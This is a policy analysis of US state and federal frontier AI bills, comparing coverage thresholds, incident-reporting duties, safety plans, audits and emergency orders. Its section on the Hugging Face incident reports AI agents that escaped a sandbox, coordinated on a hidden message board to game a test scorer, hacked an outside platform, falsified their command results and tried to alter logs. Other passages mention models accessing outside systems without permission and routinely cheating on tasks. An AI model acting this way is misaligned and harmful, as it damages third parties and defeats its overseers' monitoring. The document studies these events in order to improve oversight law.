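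Spending counts if it goes toward developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI. The cost of running finished models for customers doesn't count, and though this is a big expense for the leading companies, they would qualify without it. According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a data note from the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Even if half of that went to serving customers, two such quarters would come close to the $10 billion that the top tier requires over three years.

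SB 53 has a simpler test for its upper tier, under which a frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, according to the National Law Review. The two tests classify some companies differently. The companies below are hypothetical, and each earns its revenue evenly over three years.

| Company | Largest training run | Revenue, 36 months | AI development spending, 36 months | July FRONTIER Act | SB 53 |
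|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established AI company | 3 × 10^26 | $30 billion | $60 billion | Very large | Large |
| Younger AI company | 2 × 10^26 | $3 billion | $15 billion | Large | Large |
| Research start-up with no product | 3 × 10^26 | None | $11 billion | Lowest tier | Lowest tier |
| Software company with one big model | 1.2 × 10^26 | $40 billion | $600 million | Lowest tier | Large |
| AI company with very efficient methods | 9 × 10^25 | $30 billion | $60 billion | Not covered | Not covered |

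The start-up is a realistic case. When Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, the company said it would release no product before building superintelligence. Under the July bill, a company like this could spend $11 billion, train one of the most powerful models in the world, and never have to write a safety plan. It might not owe a transparency report either, because a frontier developer publishes that report when it deploys a model, which the bill defines as making the model available to a third party. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, only developers in the large tier must report catastrophic risks from a model's internal use. So the start-up would have to report certain incidents, such as a theft of its weights, but not a dangerous ability its staff noticed in the laboratory.

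Revenue tests are meant to protect small firms from costs they can't afford. A company that has spent $1 billion on AI development can afford an audit even if it has no customers, so the revenue condition adds little protection at the large tier. Congress could delete it there and at the very large tier, where a company that spent $15 billion on development can avoid continuous assessment because it sold only $3 billion of services. The software company in the table would stay in the lowest tier, which seems about right for a firm that trained one such model and spent modestly on it.

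### Capable models below the threshold

The last company in the table is a bigger problem because it resembles at least one real company. In a December 4, 2026 post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of these models' training compute had typically been too high.

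Reinforcement learning doesn't close the gap. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the totals include it. The post also quotes Kaplan as saying that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26. A commenter guesses that the largest Claude models still exceed the threshold, which would be consistent with the word "most".

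The July bill would cover Anthropic only if at least one Claude model exceeds the bill's compute threshold. Anthropic would then be a frontier developer, and almost certainly a very large one, but its duties would still attach mainly to its frontier models. Its safety plan would have to apply to "each frontier model", and the bill's list of reportable incidents begins with unauthorized access to the weights of a frontier model. If someone stole a leading Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, Anthropic would have no federal duty to report the theft.

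The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned of the opposite, that advances in computing could push more models over SB 53's threshold. That may yet happen at some companies, but Kaplan's figures suggest that better training methods can outpace the growth in computing, at least for models near the frontier.

A fixed computing threshold can quickly become outdated. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts many models and tests on one scale of ability and estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level falls about sixfold a year. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* uses a much slower rate, saying that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. If a model needs exactly 10^26 operations, the two rates imply these totals for equally able models built later.

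| Time since the law's drafting | Efficiency rises sixfold a year | Efficiency doubles every 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5.9 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Developers could match that model while staying below even the European threshold after about 15 months on the faster estimate, or after more than four years on the slower one. Both estimates are averages across many kinds of test, and efficiency may improve at a different rate in the abilities that matter most for catastrophic risk, such as biology. But a statute takes years to pass and amend, so under either estimate the law needs a way to update the threshold.

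The July bill allows only increases in the computing threshold. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would write the act's rules, "may by regulation increase" the computing, revenue and spending thresholds. The same subsection directs the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others, "taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Those advances are the main reason to lower the computing threshold. But an Under Secretary who applied these criteria and concluded that dangerous models now need only 3 × 10^25 operations could not lower the threshold to match.

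The drafters were probably worried about the problem Orrick described, that as computing gets cheaper, small companies will fall under a law meant for large ones. A power to raise the threshold addresses that problem, but it cannot be used to cover a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations.

### Four ways to repair the test

Congress could allow the threshold to be raised or lowered. This would need little redrafting, since the July bill already includes criteria and a review at least every two years. Developers would still know before training whether the standards cover them, and the test would stay simple.

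However, the procedure would need to be faster. New thresholds take effect at least 180 days after publication, so a change could lag by two and a half years. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, it would improve about 88-fold in that time. Companies would also face more uncertainty, because a future regulator could lower the threshold enough to cover hundreds of them. Congress could limit that risk by letting the regulator change the threshold every year but requiring a new statute to lower it below, say, 10^25.

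An earlier version of California's SB 53 let the state attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) recorded that, in response to opposition, the final version replaced this power with an annual report of recommendations to the legislature. The first report is due by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. It could give Congress early guidance on how to revise the threshold, though the California department that writes it can only recommend changes.

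People also disagree about what an adjustable threshold should track. If the danger is a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, the threshold should fall as that ability gets cheaper to develop, and the law will eventually cover universities and small firms. If the danger is new abilities that nobody has studied yet, the threshold should stay near the most advanced models, and the law can stop covering older abilities as society adapts to them. The July bill's definition of catastrophic risk fits the first view better, but its promise to regulate only a handful of companies depends on the second. If Congress doesn't choose between these views, a regulator will do so case by case.

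A second option is to test what models can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one such test for biological weapons, in which novices attempt a simulation of a core sequence of steps, some with access to the model and some without. Evaluators then measure how much access improves the novices' success. A statute could target the danger directly by covering any model that improves success by more than a set amount, whether it is an efficient Claude model or a small specialized one.

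Capability tests do badly on California's criteria. A developer can't test a model until it has trained it, so it would learn only after training whether the law applied. Trials with human novices take time and money, and the results depend on how hard the evaluators try to get good work out of the model. A developer that wants to avoid coverage has a reason not to test thoroughly. Someone also has to decide which models to test, probably by using a lower computing threshold as a filter.

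A fixed score would also become outdated. One common measure of a model's ability is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation group METR, found that on tasks that mostly involve software, this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. They also found that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, which would make disputed results more common.

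Pretraining loss is a cheaper measure, which shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies use limits based partly on loss to pace their own progress. Loss would be a poor test of legal coverage because it would miss too many differences in ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports from Kaplan's data that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's o3 had a worse loss than GPT-4.5 but scored higher, 149 to 137. Companies also measure loss on different data, so a regulator would need a common test set. Kaplan favors combining measures of final ability with evidence of whether models can evade monitoring and how much AI development they do themselves.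 That might suit a regulator with staff inside the companies, but it is too complicated for deciding who has to register.

The third option is to cover companies by what they spend. The July bill uses spending to sort frontier developers into tiers, but only after one of their models has crossed 10^26 operations. Congress could remove that threshold and cover any company that has spent over $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in 36 months, along with all its advanced models. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a company can have enormous amounts of it without using 10^26 operations on a single model. Accountants could check the spending total, and executives would know it long before they trained anything.

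A spending test also has weaknesses. The July bill's definition covers AI of any kind, so a carmaker developing self-driving software could be covered without having a language model. Companies would argue over how to divide the cost of chips that train models on some days and serve customers on others. A cheap distilled model from a small firm would not be covered. If efficiency keeps improving, the cost of developing a model with a given ability will fall along with the computing it requires. A spending test therefore identifies the leading companies more reliably than it identifies every company with a dangerous model.

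Finally, Congress could let the regulator designate individual models or companies. The European Commission can do this under the AI Act for a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, using criteria that include its abilities and number of users. Designation is the only one of the four options that could cover a small company's biology model without also covering hundreds of harmless models.

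Designation gives officials discretion, so an administration could designate a company it disliked and spare a friendly one. Developers also could not predict the outcome before training. American experience with banking law suggests that designation is slow, too. A council of federal regulators designated the insurer MetLife as important to financial stability in December 2014. MetLife sued, a federal judge struck down the decision in March 2016, and the government dropped its appeal in 2018. A frontier model would be obsolete well before the end of such a case, so a designation would have to take effect while the company challenged it.

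### Coverage in the newer bills

Errors in the coverage test would matter more under the proposals of late 2026. A company covered by mistake would only have to publish some reports under the July bill, but under the MONITOR Act it would need approval before releasing its model. A model that the threshold missed would skip the approval process intended for such models. Hashim and colleagues compare the powers in the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act but don't give a coverage test for any of them.

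SAFE would change the balance between the remedies because its government evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment. The bill would also let CAISI require "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development. A regulator with those powers would routinely measure models' capabilities and the resources used to develop them, so using the same measurements to decide which models and companies to cover would take little extra work. The revised FRONTIER Act and MONITOR would rely on independent verification organizations, whose results might also help decide coverage if the regulator could see them.

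For a statute drafted now, the best main test is probably company spending combined with a low computing threshold. The statute would cover a company that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in 36 months, whatever its revenue, and had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations. The company's duties would apply to all its models above that threshold. This test would cover the start-up without a product and a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, but not the carmaker or the university laboratory. Each year the regulator would raise or lower both figures within limits set by Congress.

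The federal standards would still not cover a small firm with a dangerous biology model. Congress could let regulators designate such a model for coverage, but only after a written finding about that particular model and subject to quick court review. Regulators would rarely need this power today, but they will need it more often if the cost of developing dangerous abilities keeps falling.

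## Writing the federal duty to report safety incidents

A federal statute can require the developers it covers to tell the government when something goes badly wrong with a model. Without this requirement, officials depend on what companies choose to disclose. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an Institute for Law & AI analysis, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that mandatory reports are especially useful while a technology is new, because real incidents can help settle disagreements about how risky it is.

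SB 53, RAISE, Illinois's SB 315, GAAIA and the July FRONTIER Act all require developers to report *critical safety incidents*, but they differ in how they define that term, how fast developers must report and who receives the report.

| Text | Stolen weights or loss of control, without injury | Model deceives its developer | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
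| SB 53 (California) | Not reportable | Reportable, with conditions | Discovery | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE (New York) | Not reportable | Reportable, with conditions | Determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Not reportable | Reportable, with conditions | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
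| GAAIA | Reportable | Not listed | Discovery | 15 days | CAISI |
| July FRONTIER Act | Reportable | Reportable, with conditions | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |

The New York row describes the law as amended. Governor Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). They brought the act closer to California's and delayed its enforcement to January 1, 2027.

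### What counts as an incident

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) lists four kinds of safety incident, and Arnold and Llerena note that California and New York define the term identically. Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the same condition applies to loss of control of a model. The other two kinds are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about and a model's deception of its developer.

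If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a developer's best model, these laws would not require the developer to report the theft until it led to an injury. As Arnold and Llerena point out, a government learns little from a report that arrives only after mass casualties.

The July U.S. House bill drops the injury requirement for stolen weights and loss of control. GAAIA had done the same, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but left out deception. A drafter who wants early warning should follow the July bill.

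Four of the five texts cover deception, and all four set the same conditions. The model must use deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The exception for evaluations protects tests in which developers deliberately tempt models to deceive them. If every positive result became an incident, developers would have a reason to stop running them. The condition about catastrophic risk is harder to defend, because a developer may need weeks of investigation to learn whether a model was hiding something and how dangerous that was. Arnold and Llerena object that the law shouldn't require a company to have this information before reporting, since a report is supposed to produce it.

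The July bill also doesn't define "loss of control". An AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own) might keep working for ten seconds after being told to stop, or it might copy itself to a server abroad. The bill doesn't specify where between these two cases the duty to report begins.

### When the clock starts and how long it runs

In the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it, and GAAIA copied that rule. Illinois and the July bill instead give the developer 72 hours from when it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred.

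The trigger can matter more than the number of days. For example, engineers might notice on a Monday morning that someone has copied a model's weights to an outside server, and investigators might confirm the theft a week later. Under the July bill, the report is due on Thursday morning, provided the first evidence supported a reasonable belief. Under GAAIA, the company could argue that it discovered the theft only when investigators confirmed it, and report as late as 22 days after the first evidence.

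New York's version, quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, gives a company 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when it determines that the incident occurred or reasonably believes that it did. A company could argue that the "or" lets it count from the later date. The July bill avoids this dispute by using a single test.

California, Illinois, GAAIA and the July bill all shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The July bill's version is poorly drafted in two ways. Its 24-hour period starts when the developer "discovers" the incident, so it could start later than the ordinary 72-hour period. The urgent report also goes to a law enforcement agency, and the 72-hour duty applies "except as provided" in the paragraph on urgent reports. A company could read this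 to mean that once it has reported to law enforcement, it doesn't have to report to the Under Secretary. Illinois states the two duties separately, with no such exception. The federal text should do the same, and should start both periods when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred.

Short deadlines have a drawback because a company's best engineers spend the first three days containing the problem and may misunderstand it. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where a fast report would interfere with the response, the law could require a simple notice first and a thorough report after the company has resolved the incident. The July bill lets a developer amend its report but doesn't require it to, so a company could send three lines within 72 hours and nothing more. A second deadline for a thorough report, perhaps 30 days later, would prevent this.

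### Who receives the report, and who else sees it

California's incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. New York is creating a specialized office in the department that regulates its banks and insurers. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, fees on developers will fund the office. A federal agency receiving the reports could more easily consult the intelligence agencies about a theft of model weights.

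The state laws require very little information. California and Illinois require the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. The July bill requires much the same information but lets the Under Secretary add to this by regulation. Arnold and Llerena list questions the regulation could include, among them how secure the test environment was, how long the company took to notice the problem, whether it had seen similar behavior before, and when it alerted the people affected.

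Under the July bill, the Under Secretary must limit access to reports to staff "with a specific need to know the information". State attorneys general may also opt in to receive the reports. This partly compensates the states for losing their own reporting rules, and it means that other officials would have the evidence if the Commerce Department ignored a report. But it also creates a security problem, because if every attorney general opted in, more than 50 offices would hold descriptions of weaknesses that a developer might not have fixed yet. Under the bill, the Under Secretary "may" write rules for sending the reports securely. The bill should require these rules, which could let a developer withhold technical details from the state copies until it has fixed the weakness.

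The bill is also unclear about public access to incident reports. California and Illinois exempt these reports from their public records laws. Under the July bill, material that developers and their assessors submit for independent verification is exempt from the federal Freedom of Information Act, but incident reports fall under a different section, which has no exemption. To withhold a report from a journalist who requested it, the Commerce Department would have to rely on general exemptions, such as the one for confidential business information. Access to a copy in a state attorney general's office would depend on that state's law. Companies will probably write more candid reports if they know who can read them, so Congress should specify this in the bill. An exemption that expired after a few years would eventually let researchers study the reports.

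Confidentiality can also keep information from people who need it. Neither the California and Illinois laws nor the July bill requires a developer to warn a company after the developer's model attacks it. Arnold and Llerena want the government to be able to pass warnings to vulnerable companies and, where appropriate, to the public.

The public would get less than the attorneys general do. By January 1, 2028, and every year after, the Under Secretary would have to send Congress and the president "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents. The report would leave out anything that could compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. California's yearly summaries begin in January 2027, and Illinois's first is due by January 1, 2029. Anonymity is difficult when the law covers only a handful of companies, because an account of even one incident may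 identify the developer. Cautious officials might therefore publish only a total. If the law required a quarterly count of each kind of incident, the public could at least see whether incidents were becoming more common.

### Risks inside the company

A developer can discover a danger before any incident occurs. In August 2026 OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had paused some internal work on the model. Finding a dangerous ability in a test is not a critical safety incident under any of the five texts, though a government would want to know about it.

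The July bill also requires large frontier developers to send a confidential summary of an assessment of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models. They must do this at least every three months, or on another schedule the Under Secretary accepts. Developers use their most capable models internally before anyone else can, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. Attorneys general who opt in would receive these summaries as well as the incident reports.

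California already has a similar rule. The reporting portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page accepts both incident reports and internal-use summaries. But SB 53 lets a developer choose a different schedule by announcing it in writing, and it requires a summary of "any assessment", so a developer that does no assessments has nothing to submit. Arnold and Llerena warn that rules of this kind reward companies for skipping assessments or doing them carelessly. The July bill's wording, "an assessment", suggests that the developer must do one, but the bill sets no minimum content. The bill could require each summary to name the unreleased models in use, the dangerous abilities that testers found, and every time a model got past its restrictions.

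A quarterly schedule is slow for the most serious findings. If testers had discovered Astra's abilities the day after OpenAI sent a summary, the government might not have learned of them for three months. The statute could require a separate notice within days whenever a model crosses a danger threshold in the developer's safety plan.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data sets.

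METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, later studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that between July 7 and July 13 about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The most common motive in their recorded reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

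Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged its part on July 21. The agents had accessed five customer data sets, according to a Hugging Face statement cited in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), but nobody reported an injury.

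Only SB 53 was in force at the time. Governor J.B. Pritzker had signed the Illinois act on July 6, but it does not take effect until January 1, 2027, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes.

The incident involved no deaths, injuries or enormous damage, so it could meet the state definition only as a case of deception. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it uncertain whether the incident met each condition, and considered the link to catastrophic risk the hardest to prove. Findings published in August strengthen the case for deception somewhat. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents deliberately falsified the recorded results of their own commands, and some tried to alter logs. But Greenblatt adds that the false results were trials and easy to notice, and that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A court would have to decide whether fooling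 an automatic scorer subverts a developer's "controls or monitoring".

SB 53 excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so the statute's wording is narrower than KQED's report that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. On catastrophic risk, the state could have argued that the law lists autonomous cyberattacks as a possible cause of catastrophe and that hundreds of agents had just carried one out. OpenAI could have answered that access to five data sets falls far short of $1 billion in damage.

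California officials took the narrow view. On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

GAAIA and the July bill would probably have made the incident reportable as a loss of control, without proof of deception or injury. OpenAI might have replied that it never lost control because it could have shut the agents down. That argument would be weak, since the agents were inside another company's systems and OpenAI had not yet connected them to the attack.

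The table below treats all five texts as if they had been in force. It assumes that at least one of the models exceeded 10^26 training operations and that OpenAI knew what had happened by July 21 at the latest.

| Text | Reportable? | Latest deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Doubtful; Cal OES said no | August 5 | Cal OES |
| RAISE | Doubtful | July 24 | New York's new office |
| SB 315 | Doubtful | July 24 | Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general |
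| GAAIA | Probably | August 5 | CAISI |
| July FRONTIER Act | Probably | July 24 | Under Secretary, with copies to attorneys general who opted in |

The deadline under the July bill might have been much earlier. OpenAI staff told a security conference that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and Mission Local reports that the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity that month. If the message boards already amounted to a loss of control, OpenAI should have reported them weeks before the attack, and an official might have asked how secure the sandboxes were. If it lost control only when the agents reached the internet, it had nothing to report until July.

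A list of events that engineers can recognize would settle most of these arguments. A developer would have to report when a model reached a network the developer had tried to keep it off, entered someone else's systems without permission, or tampered with the records staff use to monitor it. Under Arnold and Llerena's approach, loss of control or deception would still be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary. They would also let an agency refine the rules over time. The July bill lets the Under Secretary add questions to the reporting form, but not incidents to the list.

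### Filings in California since January 2026

SB 53's reporting duty took effect on January 1, 2026, but as of early December there was no public count of the reports developers had filed. The public also can't see the reports because they are exempt from the public records law, a limit that CalMatters (2025) pointed out before SB 53 took effect. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

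The incidents that the law misses are better documented. California's November complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 losses of control during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, Xinhua reports. Mission Local describes incidents at Anthropic and Meta in which models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems, and one in May in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. SB 53 did not cover those either. So if Cal OES's first summary shows few or no incidents, the law's narrow definition may be the main reason.

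A company might also fail to report an incident that does qualify. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. OpenAI now supports a stronger law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

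### Too many reports, too few readers

A broader definition could produce more reports than officials can use. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, and Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If each attempt counted as a loss of control, a large developer might have to file several reports a day. Banking rules can encourage this kind of over-reporting, because banks risk penalties for missing a suspicious transaction but seldom for reporting a harmless one. In fiscal year 2023, financial institutions sent the Treasury about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports.

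The July bill's two channels could separate urgent incidents from routine ones. The 72-hour duty would cover stolen weights, intrusions into other people's systems and serious tampering with monitoring. Developers would log lesser failures, such as an escape attempt stopped by the sandbox, and attach the log to their quarterly summary. This resembles METR's proposal that companies record incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones. The statute should also treat related events as one incident, so that 700 agents attacking one platform would require one report.

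The July bill requires the Under Secretary to review every incident report that developers submit, but it provides no dedicated money for the work. Its fees on large developers cover only the cost of registering them. Extending those fees to incident review would not cost developers much. A team of 20 specialists at $300,000 each would cost $6 million a year, while every company in the large tier has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. The team would also need authority to ask follow-up questions. The bill would let the Under Secretary order an extra outside assessment after an incident at a very large developer, but it gives no similar power over smaller developers.

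Companies will have less time for useful detail if they must describe the same incident to several governments. From January 2027, a developer could owe separate reports to three states, and a federal floor would add a fourth report. One shared form would help, and SB 53 already allows California to accept equivalent federal reporting.

### Injuries to chatbot users

If a chatbot encouraged a depressed teenager to attempt suicide and the teenager died, the company would probably not have to report it under any of the five texts. One death is far below the catastrophic threshold. The state laws cover a loss of control that causes a single death, but a chatbot working more or less as its developer built it is not out of control. Deception counts only if the model deceives its developer, so lying to a customer is not an incident. Many chatbots also run on models trained with fewer than 10^26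 operations, for which California and Illinois encourage reports but don't require them.

It makes sense to keep most of these cases out of the federal channel. A small office of specialists in cyberattacks and biological weapons would be poorly suited to handle thousands of reports about individual injuries, whereas state attorneys general could use them to enforce consumer protection law. Illinois HB 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, shows how a state might collect them. As introduced by Rep. Daniel Didech, the bill would have the attorney general set up a mechanism for reporting safety incidents that involve chatbots as well as frontier models. Members of the public could use it too, so families could report injuries that a company had missed or kept quiet about.

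The federal rule for medical devices suggests a workable test for when a company must report. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration after learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. Because the rule says "may have", the company can report without first settling the cause. A state could apply the same test to companies that operate chatbots, with protections for users' medical privacy. A single report would prove little, but if 40 families described similar conversations in the month after a company updated its model, an attorney general would have good reason to investigate.

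The July bill could block part of this channel, although Trahan's office describes its preemption as limited to catastrophic risk. The bill bars new state duties on developers to report "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and that phrase has no such limit. States could still require reports about minors, because the bill preserves laws that protect them. To require reports about adult victims, a state would have to argue that it was regulating the company as a deployer. OpenAI, which both develops and operates ChatGPT, could still claim protection, because the bill's definition of a developer excludes only companies that do nothing but deploy. Adding "that could cause catastrophic harm" to the quoted phrase would leave states free to collect reports about adults as well.

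## Setting the federal duties on safety plans, audits and emergency orders

Besides incident reports, which reach officials after something has gone wrong, the July FRONTIER Act includes duties meant to prevent incidents and a power to stop a dangerous model. In exchange, states could no longer add their own rules on safety disclosures and outside audits. A state official weighing this trade needs to know whether the federal duties are at least as strong as the ones the state would lose.

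### Duties at each tier

Every frontier developer would publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an old one. Under the U.S. House bill, the report mostly contains basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. It must also give the results of any catastrophic-risk assessment the developer did under its safety plan. But developers in the lowest tier don't need a safety plan, so they could leave that part blank.

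Large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a safety plan, which the bill calls a *frontier AI framework*. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model's abilities are dangerous, how it tests for them, and how it uses the results to decide whether to release the model or use it internally. It must also cover how the company secures the model's weights and responds to incidents. If a company promises to test whether every model could help with biological weapons and then skips a test, it faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

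The company can change these promises, however, and has 30 days after a significant change to publish a justification. A company whose new model crossed its own danger threshold could raise the threshold, release the model the same week and explain the decision a month later. Congress could close this gap by requiring the company to notify the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security before it weakens a framework.

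A large developer must hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it has followed its framework. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor the records and staff access needed for the work, and must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

A very large developer must also hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the Under Secretary licenses. The IVO monitors the company continuously and reports to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. If the IVO delivers a report on March 1, the company has until March 15 to describe its corrections, and the IVO then has a week to judge them. By March 31 the company must send the government a response that includes the IVO's judgment. If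 new information undermines the IVO's conclusions, the IVO has seven days to send a further report.

### Following a plan and having a good one

The annual audit checks whether a company follows its plan, while the IVO judges whether the plan and the company's safeguards are good enough. Suppose a company plans to ask each new model 20 questions about pathogens and release it if fewer than five answers are dangerous. An auditor would confirm that staff asked the questions and counted the dangerous answers correctly. An IVO would have to decide whether 20 questions can reveal much about a model's abilities, and whether four dangerous answers are acceptable.

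IVOs would measure safeguards against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", a term that also appears in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's summary of GAAIA. The July bill defines it as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. This amounts to a comparison of expected values:

expected benefits > probability of catastrophe × harm if it happens

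For example, a model that will bring $50 billion in benefits might also help someone start a pandemic that kills a million people. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so the harm would be $13 trillion. The model passes if the chance of the pandemic is 0.1%, because the expected harm is $13 billion, but fails if the chance is 1%, because the expected harm is then $130 billion. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions.

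The test also becomes more lenient as models become more useful. A model expected to bring $1 trillion in benefits would pass with a 7% chance of causing that pandemic, even if a $10 million safeguard could remove most of the risk, because the definition compares only total benefits with total risk. A better test would also require any further safeguard that costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent.

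A failed assessment may have few consequences. The July bill penalizes a developer that refuses to hire an IVO, denies it access or misses a deadline. It doesn't expressly require the developer to make the IVO's recommended corrections or reach the acceptable level. The Under Secretary's rules on IVOs must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", but that phrase appears among licensing provisions and may refer only to correcting the IVO itself. A developer could receive a failing report, describe some modest changes and keep its model on the market. Having to publish a redacted version of the report would embarrass the developer, but the government could stop the model only through an emergency order.

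Minimum standards for frameworks could let the government reject a bare outline like the one xAI published in California. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the standards, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says frameworks must conform to them. But the bill's section on frameworks doesn't state that duty, and the bill's penalties apply to violations of that section. Adding a sentence there that requires frameworks to conform to the standards would make the duty clear.

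### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could cover the whole model or only some uses, such as access by certain customers. An IVO that finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

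The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The company has 10 days after the order is served to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide the case. The order expires 45 days after it is served, or a week after the hearing decision if that is sooner.

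To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order, with a written finding of the facts and reasons, before the provisional one expires. The final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding on current facts. The company may challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which can overturn it if it is "arbitrary, capricious" or unlawful. Under this standard, judges review whether the Secretary had a reasoned basis for the order rather than deciding for themselves how dangerous the model is.

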